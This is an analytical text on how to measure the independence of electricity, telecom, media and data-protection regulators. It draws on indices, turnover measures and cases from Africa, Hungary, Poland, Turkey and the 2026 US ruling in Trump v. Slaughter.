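The evaluator then estimates how the main decisions affected the industry. Stern groups the outcomes under eight headings: output and consumption, efficiency, quality of supply, financial performance, capacity and investment, prices, competition, and social indicators such as affordability. He warns that regulators often have a fairly minor influence on these outcomes. He attributes poor results in California and Ukraine to badly designed markets, in Argentina to an economic crisis, and in Russia and India to inconsistent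 government policy or governments that would not let the regulator do its job. His rule of thumb is that bad regulation almost always contributes to bad outcomes, though good regulation is not always enough to prevent them.

The handbook has quick, mid-level and in-depth versions of the assessment. Only the in-depth version should probably estimate effects on outcomes. Evaluators tried the method on Jamaica's Office of Utility Regulation, and Stern's master's students also used it. Early results suggested that only fairly major decisions have a detectable effect, and that detecting it requires consistent data over a long period for the country and preferably for similar ones. A quick evaluation can still find obvious mistakes and weak rules. Stern recommends repeating evaluations every three to five years, which would also show whether a regulator's conduct changed after an election.

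### Who really sets the tariff

Electricity tariffs are a good test of independence because the decision comes up repeatedly, the result is public, and ministers care about it. Suppose the invented electricity regulator from the scoring table, which scores 0.66 on Gilardi's index, operates in a country where the state owns the power company. The statute gives the regulator sole authority over prices. The tariff starts at €100 per megawatt-hour, which covers the full cost, and costs rise by 10 percent a year. The company sells five million megawatt-hours a year.

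| Year | Full cost per megawatt-hour | Tariff customers pay | Company's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | €100 | None |
| 1 | €110 | €100 | €50 million |
| 2 | €121 | €100 | €105 million |
| 3 | €133 | €100 | €166 million |

In year 1 the regulator approves a tariff of €110. The minister, who appoints the company's directors, asks them not to charge it, and they comply. In years 2 and 3 the company doesn't apply for an increase, so the regulator has no request to approve.

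The statute still scores 0.66, and the regulator has an adequate budget and the same head, who has no party ties. But the government has set the price throughout, and by year 3 the price covers only 75 percent of the cost. An assessor who looks for overruled decisions will find one in year 1 and none afterwards, and could wrongly conclude that relations had improved.

A private power station that sells to this company is also harmed. Its contract price is still €55 per megawatt-hour, but if the company pays all its suppliers 75 percent of what it owes, the station's owner receives about €41 and loses much of the investment, as if the minister had cut the price directly.

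An assessor should therefore record the tariff the regulator approved, the tariff customers paid, when each took effect, and who covered any difference. If parliament had voted a subsidy of €166 million for year 3, the company would have recovered its costs and the regulator's calculation would still have determined its revenue. A government can legitimately choose to subsidise electricity, but the regulator has lost control of the price when a lower tariff replaces the approved one and nobody covers the difference.

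Portugal's government overruled its regulator more openly in 2006, when it limited the rise in household electricity tariffs to 6 percent instead of about 16. An assessor can measure that interference from the two figures alone. When a state company holds back a tariff application, as in the example, someone has to calculate the tariff the regulator would have approved.

That calculation can be contentious, because a company's reported costs may include waste. If the regulator finds that a well-run company could supply power for €105, refusing a tariff of €110 is a sign of good regulation. A published explanation helps distinguish that refusal from one made to please a minister.

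Tariff levels are hard to interpret without knowing the cost of supply. Nairametrics' *Top 10 African countries with the cheapest electricity prices in Q1 2026* (2026) notes that many countries with cheap power rely on subsidies, state-controlled prices or abundant hydropower. Only the first two necessarily involve the government, since a dam can make electricity cheap under any regulator. Household prices can also be misleading. In Cameroon, households pay $0.088 per kilowatt-hour and businesses pay $0.180. If each group used half the power, the electricity company would earn an average of about $0.134 per kilowatt-hour, about 50% more than the household price.

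### The African index and similar tools

The African Development Bank has measured electricity regulation across the continent since 2018 with its Electricity Regulatory Index. The 2024 edition has three parts. Governance covers the legal and institutional set-up, substance covers how the regulator puts policies and rules into practice, and outcomes covers the effects on utilities and consumers. The table compares the index with three related tools.

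Energy & Utilities' *AfDB and World Bank join to report on Africa's power regs* describes the first edition of a World Bank index for developing countries generally. *Maiden Report RERP and RKPI* (2025) is a benchmark from COMESA, the trade bloc of eastern and southern Africa. In a mapping report, the Energy Regulators Regional Association (ERRA, 2026) groups its members by how they regulate and explicitly declines to rank their progress.

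| Tool | Coverage | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| African Electricity Regulatory Index, 2024 | 43 African countries | Governance, substance and outcomes, in nearly 270 questions |
| World Bank global index, 2021 | 82 countries outside the OECD, about half in Sub-Saharan Africa | Governance and substance |
| COMESA benchmark, 2025 | Eastern and southern Africa | Independence and good governance in one item, then licensing, grid rules, transparency and access to the network |
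| ERRA mapping, 2026 | ERRA's members | Several areas of regulation, with a questionnaire based on Gilardi's index |

On the World Bank index, the average country scored 65 percent for governance and 54 percent for substance in 2021. The 11-point gap is at best a rough indication that regulators had better rules than practices, because the two scales use different questions and the same score may not mean the same thing on both.

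The average African score rose from 0.495 in 2022 to 0.668 in 2024, according to Mshana's *From Reform to Results* (2025). *Kenya, Senegal top Africa electricity regulatory performance rankings* (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2025) reports that Kenya and Senegal tied for first place at 0.892 and that the lowest score rose from about 0.10 to 0.33.

In Kenya, such a rise came mostly from the outcome score. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya leaps to top of Africa's electricity regulation index, matching Senegal* gives the country 0.854 for outcomes, 59 percent more than in 2022, which implies an earlier score of about 0.54. Its scores for governance and substance rose by a combined 3 percent. Kenya's outcome score was therefore roughly 0.4 below its substance score in 2022, but only 0.09 below it two years later.

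Power systems rarely change that fast. The Eastleigh Voice describes the outcome score as a measure of how consumers and utility operators perceive the effect of regulation, so part of the rise may reflect a change in opinion or in who answered. It may also reflect real improvements in service. Figures on outages, connections and the share of costs that tariffs cover would help to distinguish between these explanations.

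### How little independence weighs

The African index originally had no explicit weights. As in Gilardi's index, the number of questions in each group determined how much the group counted. Twesigye, Dorna and Rodriguez Pardina (2025), in *From Implicit to Explicit*, describe a review meant to correct this. They propose a statistical method for finding redundant questions, which could cut the number of questions by up to 35 percent. To weight the larger groups, they asked 56 experts from 24 African countries to compare topics in pairs and divide 100 points among them. The experts' answers raised the weight of independence from 12.5 to 18.2 percent.

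Changing the weight on independence makes less difference than it seems. Suppose a regulator scores 0.3 for independence and 0.9 on everything else in the average. Its average is 0.83 with the old weight and 0.79 with the new one. A regulator that takes instructions from the ministry could still look like one of the better ones if it publishes its rules, issues licences on time and holds hearings. A lender worried about interference should look at the independence score separately.

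Twesigye and colleagues found more than 97 percent agreement between the country rankings under the old and new weights, and present this as reassuring. The rankings therefore don't depend much on the weights, but this also means that new weights cannot correct a ranking if the answers are wrong. The experts worked for regulators and utilities. Regulators have an obvious interest in ranking autonomy highly, though they may also know best how much it matters.

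### Turnover in Latin America

Such scores can be checked against departure dates. Hanretty and Koop cite two studies that applied turnover measures to regulators. Montoya and Trillas (2009) studied Latin American telecom regulators, and Jordana and Ramió (2010) found Latin American regulators less independent than Western European ones.

Much of Latin America has presidents with fixed terms, so a regulator there can score low on independence even if no head leaves early. Suppose a law gives a telecom regulator's head a four-year term that starts a few months after each president takes office. Over 20 years, five presidents each appoint a new head, and every head serves the full term. TOR is 0.25, only slightly above the Western European average of 0.19, but VUL is 1 because a new head follows every change of government. On Hanretty and Koop's combined scale, the agency scores about −2.5,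 below the lowest of their 87 agencies.

The low score is fair in one sense, since each president gets to choose the regulator. But the statute causes the problem, and legislators could fix it by starting the regulator's term in the middle of the presidency. Another agency might have a good statute and the same VUL because each new president forces its head out, and changing the law would probably do little there. An assessor can distinguish the two cases by checking whether each head left before the legal term ended.

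### Whether independent regulators bring more electricity

Lenders care about independence largely because they expect it to bring investment and better service. Kogueda, Bassongui and Bendoma (2025), in *Do independent regulatory authorities impact electricity supply in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, tested this with data on 40 countries from 2000 to 2021. They found that independent regulation increased electricity generation, access to electricity and the share of demand that suppliers met. It had no significant effect on power lost in the network or to theft.

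Their method, propensity score matching, estimates how likely each country was to have an independent regulator, given its other characteristics. It then compares countries that had one with countries that were about equally likely to have one but did not. This is better than comparing all countries with and without one, because those with one may already have been richer or growing faster.

Matching can only adjust for characteristics that the researchers measured. Suppose a lender finances a new dam on condition that the government sets up a regulator. Generation rises after the regulator is set up, but the dam would have produced the same power without it. Unless the data include the loan, matching would attribute the increase to the regulator.

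The study would also understate the effect of independence if it counted every legally independent regulator, even where ministers set tariffs in practice. Suppose regulators that set tariffs themselves raise access by 10 percentage points, those that are independent only on paper have no effect, and the sample is split evenly between the two. The study would find an average effect of 5 points, half the effect of the regulators that set tariffs.

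The result for losses is plausible, since cutting them depends on repairs, meters and bill collection. A regulator can fine a private company that neglects these, but a state-owned company may ask the treasury for money to cover the fine.

Generation and access depend on many things besides regulation, so some researchers look at outcomes that would more directly show investors whether the government had kept its promise to them. *Do Regulation and Institutional Design Matter for Infrastructure Sector Performance?* (2007), a World Bank paper, tests whether regulation aligns tariffs with costs and reduces opportunistic renegotiation of contracts.

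*Developments in Best-Practice Regulation*, by contrast, argues that assessors should judge regulators mainly by how the industry performs, and treats studies, rules and decided cases only as inputs. This approach is reasonable for deciding whether a regulator is worth its cost, but it is a poor way to measure independence, because a minister who sets sensible tariffs can produce good results without an independent regulator. Including outcomes also makes the African index awkward for research, because anyone who uses the overall score to predict access or reliability is partly predicting outcomes from opinions about those same outcomes. A cleaner test would leave out the outcome part and check whether changes in governance scores come before changes in measured results.

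### Copied laws and convenient answers

A government can copy a foreign statute much more easily than it can copy the courts, civil service and finances that make the statute work elsewhere. Suppose a model law allows dismissal of the regulator's head only for misconduct, with an appeal to the courts. The government unlawfully dismisses a head two years into her five-year term, and her case takes four years. She may win compensation, but her term has already ended, and the government has had its own choice of regulator for the three years she had left. In a country where the courts decide within two months, the same clause could return her to office.

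This objection fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that actual independence depends on the rule of law as well as on the statute. Brown and colleagues address it in a chapter on transitional systems, which suit a country's starting conditions better than the full model would. Those conditions include the government's commitment and capacity, and whether its utilities are run commercially. However, a transitional system may never develop further. According to PPIAF, most countries have created units inside a ministry to monitor private transport operators, and conflicts of interest emerge quickly when an operator disagrees with the government.

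Self-reported scores are also unreliable when a law has been copied, since an official can truthfully answer that the law gives the regulator authority over tariffs even if a minister decides them. If scores are connected to aid, officials are more tempted to describe the law instead of the practice. The African Development Bank uses its index in technical assistance to 13 countries, including Kenya, according to Zawya's *African Development Bank (AfDB) Approves New Program to Help African Countries*. A government might want a high score to impress investors, or a low one to show that it needs help.

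Questions are better when somebody else can check the answers. In a questionnaire, assessors can request the last three tariff orders, the date each took effect and the price on a household bill the following month, instead of asking "Does the regulator set tariffs?" If the order sets a tariff of €110 but the bill shows €100, the assessor should ask the power company who told it to charge less.

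## How governments took over regulators in Hungary, Poland and Turkey

Most evidence on regulators' independence comes from countries whose governments interfere only occasionally. In Hungary, Poland and Turkey, one party held power for years and set out to control the regulators. All three are standard cases of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of checks on power by an elected government. The governing parties mostly changed the law instead of ignoring it, so the cases show how well legal protections hold up against a government that can rewrite them.

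### Hungary's media authority

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. That summer it merged the telecom regulator and the broadcasting board into the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH). Orbán chose Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament, to head it for a nine-year term. In the autumn parliament also elected her to chair the Media Council, the part of the NMHH that awards radio frequencies and fines broadcasters. Fidesz nominated the other four members, who also received nine-year terms.

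On paper, the Media Council was strongly protected. Its members' nine-year term gets the highest mark for term length on Gilardi's index, and parliament could elect them only by a two-thirds vote, which normally forces a government to agree on candidates with the opposition. Because Fidesz had two-thirds of the seats, it could fill the council alone, and the same rule then made it hard for any later government with a smaller majority to do so.

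Szalai died in 2013, and her successor, Monika Karas, had represented pro-Fidesz media as a lawyer. Karas resigned in October 2021, almost a year before her term ended and six months before an election. According to 444's *Magyar Péter javaslatára felmentik az NMHH elnökét* (2026), the president of the republic then appointed András Koltay for nine years, and parliament elected him to chair the Media Council about ten days later. His term would have lasted until late 2030, regardless of who won the 2022 and 2026 elections.

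*Hungary 2026* (CMPF, 2026), from a research centre that monitors media pluralism, describes the Media Council as formally autonomous but considered under government control. The best-known evidence is the case of Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government that lost its frequency in 2021. Frank (2026) recalls in *Kapuőrcsere* that the council cited legal rules, while critics said it had not applied them independently of politics.

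### The Hungarian data protection commissioner

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008 for a six-year term. In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution and replaced the commissioner with a new body, the National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH). Jóri recalls in *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* (2026) that the office and his job both disappeared on the last day of 2011. He had 33 months left to serve. The next day his predecessor, Attila Péterfalvi, became head of the new authority for a nine-year term.

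The European Commission sued, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in April 2014 (case C-288/12). EU law required data protection authorities to act with complete independence. The court reasoned that if a government can cut a term short in breach of the rules that protect it, the head of the authority will work under that threat throughout the term and may begin to show "prior compliance" with politicians. It did not require proof that Jóri had ever given way. Hanretty and Koop also count this kind of deference as a loss of independence.

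Hungary argued that it had replaced the whole institution. The court ruled that a member state may redesign its data protection office but must let the sitting head serve the full term. By then Jóri had been out of office for 27 months, and his original term had about five months left. He did not return, and Péterfalvi kept the post. In 2020 Péterfalvi was reappointed for nine more years, according to HírTV's *Erre hívta fel a figyelmet Péterfalvi Attila* (2026).

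### Poland from 2015 to 2020

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won the Polish presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. At the end of December parliament passed a law that ended the terms of the managers and supervisory boards of public television and radio. The law let the treasury minister choose their successors, and in January 2016 Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, became head of public television. That summer parliament gave the power to make these appointments to a new National Media Council, in which PiS members of parliament held three of the five seats.

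Poland's constitution already provides for a broadcasting regulator, the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT). In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal held that parliament should not have excluded KRRiT from the appointments, but the government left the new arrangement in place. The government had also gained control of KRRiT without changing any law. The members' six-year terms had expired that summer, and their successors were chosen by the president and the two chambers of parliament, all of which belonged to the same political camp.

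Parliament used a different method to remove the president of the telecom regulator, UKE. Marcin Cichy had taken office in September 2016 for a five-year term, with the support of the PiS majority. In May 2020 parliament passed a long pandemic relief act with a provision that ended his term. UKE had just launched an auction of 5G frequencies. Jacek Oko took over that September.

The European Commission opened proceedings against Poland that year, because EU telecom law allows a government to dismiss a regulator's head only if they no longer meet conditions set in advance. The proceedings did not bring Cichy back, and Oko was still in office when PiS lost power in December 2023.

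### Turkey's decrees and central bank governors

Turkey created independent regulators for banking, energy and telecommunications around 2000, under pressure from international lenders and in the hope of joining the EU. The Justice and Development Party (AKP) of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took office in 2002. In August 2011 its government used temporary powers granted by parliament to issue decree No. 649, which authorised ministers to supervise all the activities and transactions of bodies associated with their ministries, including the regulators.

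Rangoni and Thatcher cite a 2012 study by Işık Özel, who introduced the term de-delegation for these changes. She attributes them to a nationalist backlash against the agencies in a state with a highly centralised bureaucracy, where politicians and officials distrusted each other.

When Turkey adopted an executive presidency in July 2018, decrees removed the central bank governor's statutory five-year term and gave the president control of appointments. Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, then dismissed three governors in less than two years.

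| Governor | In office | Years served | Circumstances of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to July 2019 | 3.2 | Had kept the main interest rate at 24 percent |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | 1.3 | Had cut rates sharply, and the currency had fallen |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | 0.4 | Had raised the rate to 19 percent two days earlier |

Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former AKP member of parliament who had criticised high interest rates, succeeded Ağbal. He cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of 2021 and kept cutting in 2022, when inflation passed 80 percent. He stayed for more than two years, longer than Uysal and Ağbal combined.

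### Which measures would have caught each takeover

The governments used several methods, and each leaves different traces.

| Method | Case | Evidence that would have caught it | Evidence that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish and recreate | Hungary's data protection commissioner, 2011 | The gap between Jóri's departure and the legal end of his term | The new authority's turnover and statute |
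| Shorten a term by statute | Poland's UKE, 2020 | The same gap, and the text of the pandemic act | Maggetti's share of early departures |
| Pack the board | Hungary's Media Council, 2010; Poland's KRRiT, 2016 | Party ties of the members, then their decisions | Turnover, VUL, formal independence |
| Bring under a ministry | Turkey's regulators, 2011 | A reading of the general law on ministries | Turnover, VUL, the regulators' own statutes |
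| Dismiss until one complies | Turkey's central bank, 2019 to 2021 | Turnover | VUL |

VUL performs worst. If every election and every new prime minister counts as a change of government, as in Hanretty and Koop's study, Turkey had new governments in November 2015, May 2016 and July 2018. Only one governor left within six months of any of these changes. He left in April 2016, less than five months after the first, because he had completed his term. Turkey's central bank therefore gets a VUL of one in three for the period, and the measure misses all three dismissals. The three dismissed governors served 1.6 years on average, which gives a TOR of about 0.6, three times the Western European average.

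By contrast, turnover measures made the Hungarian media authority look independent. Its three heads between 2010 and mid-2026 served a little over five years on average, so its TOR is about 0.2, almost exactly the Western European average. Its VUL was zero until 2026 because Karas left before an election instead of after one. An assessor checking party ties would have noticed on the day Orbán appointed Szalai that she had spent years as a Fidesz politician.

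Koltay is harder to classify because he was an academic and a university rector. But Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter egy Facebook-posztban közölte* (2026) reports that he had joined the Media Council in 2010. According to 24.hu's *Magyar Péter felmentette az NMHH elnökét* (2026), it became public in 2024 that he also drew an unusually high salary from a college linked to Orbán's political director. Of Ennser-Jedenastik's five criteria, only closeness to a party according to media reports would have linked him to one.

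The data protection authority gets the most misleading result. By the election of April 2026, Péterfalvi had headed it for more than 14 years and no change of government had removed him. That gives it a TOR of 0.07, a VUL of zero and a score of about 1.8 on Hanretty and Koop's scale. Sweden's environmental agency got the same score under the man who stopped the prime minister's dam. An assessor who starts counting with the new authority leaves out Jóri, so the record should include any older body whose work an agency took over.

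In Poland, Cichy had served three years and eight months of his five-year term, just over two-thirds, so Maggetti's measure would not count his removal as early. Whether VUL would count it depends on a few days, because the pandemic act took effect almost exactly six months after the re-elected government took office in November 2019. Comparing his last day with the end of his legal term would have been enough to show that he left early.

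Scoring the statutes would have revealed little about most of these cases. Hungary's parliament raised the term of the data protection head from six years to nine, which improves the score. In Turkey, the 2011 decree amended the general law on how ministries work, so someone who scored only the energy regulator's own law would have found no change. An assessor who included the decree would still have recorded only a small effect. If the invented electricity regulator became fully accountable to a minister who could freely overturn its decisions, its score on Gilardi's index would fall from 0.66 to 0.63.

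### Similar attempts in established democracies

Governments in older democracies also take powers back from regulators, which is called de-delegation. Rangoni and Thatcher searched laws, newspapers and earlier research for every known de-delegation affecting the electricity and telecom regulators of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2000 and 2020, and interviewed senior officials. They found attempts at de-delegation in all five countries.

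Electricity prices were one motive. Spain's government took back control of network tariffs, which make up about 40 percent of the final price, and Britain introduced a price cap for 11 million customers in 2018. Another motive was to protect a national champion, a large domestic company that the government favours. Immediately after Spain's telecom regulator penalised Telefónica heavily, the government capped the fines the regulator could impose. Spain later merged its regulators, following a design that Telefónica had commissioned. The merger ended some officials' terms early, and the previous government had appointed both the head and the board member whom the telecom regulator lost.

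Over the whole period, though, the regulators gained more than they lost. Some governments made one-off exceptions that did not last, and others gave up or changed course. In 2010, France dropped a plan to place a government commissioner inside its telecom regulator. Italy's government took a decision about Telecom Italia's network away from the regulator but reversed itself within weeks. No government abolished a regulator without replacing it. Rangoni and Thatcher attribute much of this to the EU, which threatened legal action, enforced existing rules and passed new laws that gave regulators more powers and protection. Britain, by contrast, expanded its regulators' powers before the EU required it.

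The study's evidence fits the claim well for these five countries, but it covers only changes to formal rules, not appointments or budgets. The packing of Poland's KRRiT in 2016 would therefore not count as de-delegation. All five governments also faced elections they could lose and generally obeyed court rulings. A government that expects to stay in power for 16 years has less reason to worry about what its successors might do with the powers it takes back.

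### How far EU law protected regulators

EU rules have become more detailed over time. Bois, in *Integration via Agencification of National Administrations*, lists the latest legislation on national authorities in 12 fields, from railways to digital services. In 11 of them EU law requires statutory independence, and in six it also guarantees the authority's budget. The Court of Justice has interpreted these duties strictly in several cases:

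- In 2010 it ruled that German states could not supervise their data protection authorities, because the mere risk of political influence was enough to compromise independence (C-518/07).
- In 2014 it ruled against Hungary over Jóri.
- In 2016, in a case brought by the two Spanish telecom regulators, it held that a merger alone did not justify ending their terms early (C-424/15).
- In 2021 it ruled that Germany's government could not fix in advance how the energy regulator calculates tariffs (C-718/18).

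Germany changed its energy law in response to the 2021 ruling. Rangoni and Thatcher describe this kind of effect, which depends on a government that wants to comply.

The Polish pandemic act came four years after the Spanish ruling, which had interpreted the same rule on dismissing the heads of telecom regulators. The ruling gave the Commission a strong case, but it did not stop a government that was willing to be sued. A government can also replace a regulator in a day, long before a court case ends years later. Jóri had only five months of his term left, so reinstating him would have mattered little.

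EU law also leaves appointments to national politicians. Bois points out that these are the only institutional means of control that governments and parliaments retain. He regards EU-backed agencies as a fourth branch of government that barely answers to voters. That may be true of a railway regulator in France, but in Hungary and Poland appointments were enough for the governing party to control the media regulators. The EU also set no detailed requirements for the independence of media regulators until 2018, eight years after Fidesz had filled the Media Council.

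Turkey was a candidate for EU membership, not a member, so the EU Court of Justice had no jurisdiction over it. This may help explain why the government's takeover of regulators went further there than in Hungary and Poland, but Turkey also differed in its constitution, courts and bureaucratic traditions.

### Poland after 2023

A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December 2023, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, could veto its laws, and the coalition did not have enough votes to override him. It therefore looked for ways to act without new laws. Within a week, the culture minister used the state's rights as owner of the public media companies to dismiss their managers and supervisory boards. Citing the Constitutional Tribunal's 2016 ruling, the government argued that the National Media Council had no valid authority over these posts.

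Duda vetoed funding for the companies, and the minister put them into liquidation, which let him run them through liquidators. Registry courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. In January 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of PiS appointees, ruled against the government, which did not recognise the tribunal's authority. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had criticised the PiS media laws, had serious doubts about the method.

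KRRiT was harder to change because its members' terms ran until 2028. Its chair, Maciej Świrski, paid licence fee money into court deposits instead of to the public broadcasters. If both chambers of parliament reject KRRiT's annual report, the members' terms end, but only if the president agrees. In July 2025 the lower house voted to put Świrski on trial before the State Tribunal, which hears cases against senior officials. Such a vote suspends the accused from office. The remaining members, most of whom the old majority had chosen, then picked the next chair from among themselves.

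Poland's president, a veto player, protected almost no one in 2016, when he was an ally of the majority, but later protected the old government's appointees. An assessor therefore learns little from counting veto players without also knowing which party each one supports.

### Hungary after the election of April 2026

Péter Magyar's Tisza party beat Fidesz on 12 April 2026. It won the two-thirds majority needed to undo Orbán's constitutional changes, according to The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). Unlike Tusk, Magyar could use the same legal instruments as the government he replaced.

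- On 12 June Tisza submitted a media bill, and parliament passed it on 23 June without public consultation. Insight Hungary's *Hungary passes new media law dismantling previous public broadcaster* (2026) reports that the far-right party Mi Hazánk voted for it and Fidesz against.
- On 27 June the law took effect. Sorbán (2026), in *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*, explains that it ended the mandates of all Media Council members and introduced open competitions for their successors and for the NMHH's president.
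- On 1 July the president of the republic dismissed Koltay as head of the NMHH on Magyar's proposal. Magyar announced this in a one-sentence Facebook post without giving a reason.
- On 18 July the president, Tamás Sulyok, signed a constitutional amendment that ended his own term.
- On 22 September parliament elected the media lawyer Gábor Polyák to chair the Media Council. By October he was also the new head of the NMHH, according to Pester Lloyd's *Polyák an der Schaltstelle* (2026).

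Parliament elected only four of the six candidates for the council's other seats. 24hod.sk's *Maďarský parlament zvolil nové vedenie Mediálnej rady, kandidáti Fideszu a KDNP neuspeli* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had endorsed all six. Tisza's three nominees and the Mi Hazánk candidate won, while the nominees of Fidesz and its ally KDNP lost. The leader of Mi Hazánk called the rejection scandalous, although his own party's candidate had won. Because two of the council's seven seats are empty, Tisza's three nominees are a majority of its members.

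The new terms are much shorter. Polyák has five years, and the members have four at most, ending when the next parliament first meets. On Gilardi's index this looks like a loss of independence. The next government will be able to fill the members' seats straight away, which makes it harder for Tisza to entrench its choices. But the members will know that they need the next majority's support to stay on.

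Péterfalvi has refused to leave. In Origo's *Kemény válasz érkezett* (2026), he says that under an EU court ruling, not even a constitutional amendment can remove him. He does not name the case, but his description resembles the one that followed Jóri's removal. If it is the same case, he is relying on a judgment against a breach that he benefited from. He told Népszava, in *Péterfalvi Attila azt állítja, ő nem pezsgőzött Orbán Viktorral*, that EU law also forbids him to negotiate an early departure under political pressure.

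He overstates his protection somewhat, because the General Data Protection Regulation allows dismissal for serious misconduct. But his main point is sound, because the 2014 ruling protects a data protection head's term whoever appointed him. A government that wanted to remove him would have to prove misconduct or wait until 2029. If he serves until then despite opposition from a government with the votes to change the constitution, that will be good evidence that the ruling deters early dismissals as well as condemning them afterwards.

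### Does removing entrenched appointees restore independence?

Those who defend the removals argue that long terms no longer protected independence, because a party could appoint loyalists for nine years who would keep serving it after voters had rejected it. Koltay's term would have outlasted the new government's entire first term. IPI's *Hungary* (2026), a statement by the International Press Institute, welcomes the law as a rule-of-law oriented effort to dismantle a captured system, and accepts that there was a case for acting quickly.

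Orbán's government cut short András Baka's term as president of Hungary's Supreme Court. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that Baka nevertheless considers Magyar's approach justified if it leads to a new constitutional order.

The opposing argument is that a term gives officeholders no protection if any new majority can end it. Sulyok said that removing officeholders in this way "sets a negative precedent", according to The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office*. He had an obvious interest in saying this, as an Orbán-era appointee losing his job, but Human Rights Watch also said the constitutional changes recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International said Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure.

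The Court of Justice's reasoning about Jóri supports the critics. The Court was concerned that every later head would face the threat of early removal, and that threat is the same whether the government that cut the last term short was authoritarian or democratic. The EU's 2018 rules on media regulators also require reasons for dismissing a head, based on conditions set out in advance. If the formal decision on Koltay gave no more explanation than the Facebook post, it would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

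The critics are right that regulators have become less protected, even if the defenders are right about the new appointees. Polyák may well decide more cases without regard to the government's wishes than Koltay did. But a Hungarian regulator appointed today has seen two governments with large majorities, in 2010 and 2026, use statutes to remove regulators appointed under their predecessors, and she would be unwise to count on a third government leaving her in place. In the power station example, the chance that the next minister breaks the promise has risen, even if the current minister is better than the last.

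How much it has risen depends partly on how the members were removed. Parliament could have set grounds for removal that apply to any government's appointees and let a court decide whether each member met them. Koltay's outside salary might have been enough for a court to remove him, and the next government would then have needed comparable evidence against Polyák. But hearings and appeals could have kept the old council in charge of broadcasting for another year or two. In Poland, where the new government could not simply legislate, the dispute over KRRiT was still going on more than 18 months after the election.

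The rules for the next appointments may matter more than the removals. In *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists warns that "a personnel change alone does not create an independent regulator" and asks for open, merit-based appointments free from party influence. Serdült (2026) reached a similar view of the public media bill while it was still a draft. Her *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* finds many European-style safeguards, along with a few rules that could be abused to undermine editorial independence.

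The September vote was the first test of the new rules, and the result was mixed. The competition for the chair was open, and the winning candidates received votes from more than one party. But the largest opposition party has no nominee on the council, and the governing party could have given it one. The Media Council's decisions on licences and fines for pro-government and opposition broadcasters will be better evidence of its independence than its membership, especially the first decision that goes against Tisza.

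## The loss of removal protection at most United States agencies

The Hungarian and Polish governments usually changed the law before removing regulators. In the United States, President Trump dismissed members of independent commissions while the law still protected them, and the Supreme Court later struck down that protection. Congress never amended the statutes, so an assessor who scored them in 2024 and again in late 2026 would give them the same score both times.

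### The 2025 order and firings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices mergers and unfair business practices. Under its 1914 statute, five commissioners serve seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Roosevelt fired a commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any such reason, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor*. Congress then used the same design for many other agencies.

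Just after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In February, he issued an executive order requiring many independent agencies to send major draft rules to a White House office for review, as ordinary executive agencies had long been required to do. Legal scholars had disagreed about whether a president could require this. Datla and Revesz (2013) had argued in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* that a president could, unless Congress exempted an agency.

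When Trump took office, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later. In March he fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities".

Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The appeals court left the order in place because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and removal clause. The Supreme Court suspended the order in September 2025 and took the case. By July 2026 Trump had dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

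### The ruling of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion starts from the constitutional clause that gives "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts argues that officials who carry out the laws use the president's power, not their own, and that the president must be able to dismiss them at will because voters hold him responsible for what they do. He supports this with a debate in the first Congress in 1789 and a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster.

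The case then depended on whether the FTC exercises executive power. In 1935 the Court said it did not and called its duties "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Roberts replies that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues for penalties, all of which are ways of executing the law. He concludes that the dismissal clause is unconstitutional, and he overrules what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

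Roberts also argues that protection from the president does not free an agency from politics, because Congress gains the influence that the president loses. If so, the ruling partly replaces dependence on Congress with dependence on the president. But Roberts bases this claim on earlier legal writing, not on evidence of how commissioners behaved. Congress also keeps its main means of influence, which are funding and the Senate's vote on nominees.

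In a dissent that Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, Justice Sotomayor points out that impeachment is the only kind of removal the Constitution mentions. Congress has created commissions whose members are protected from removal since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted them. She agrees that officials should answer to the president, but thinks that continuity and impartiality matter too, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them. Roberts objects that her approach would let Congress put most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

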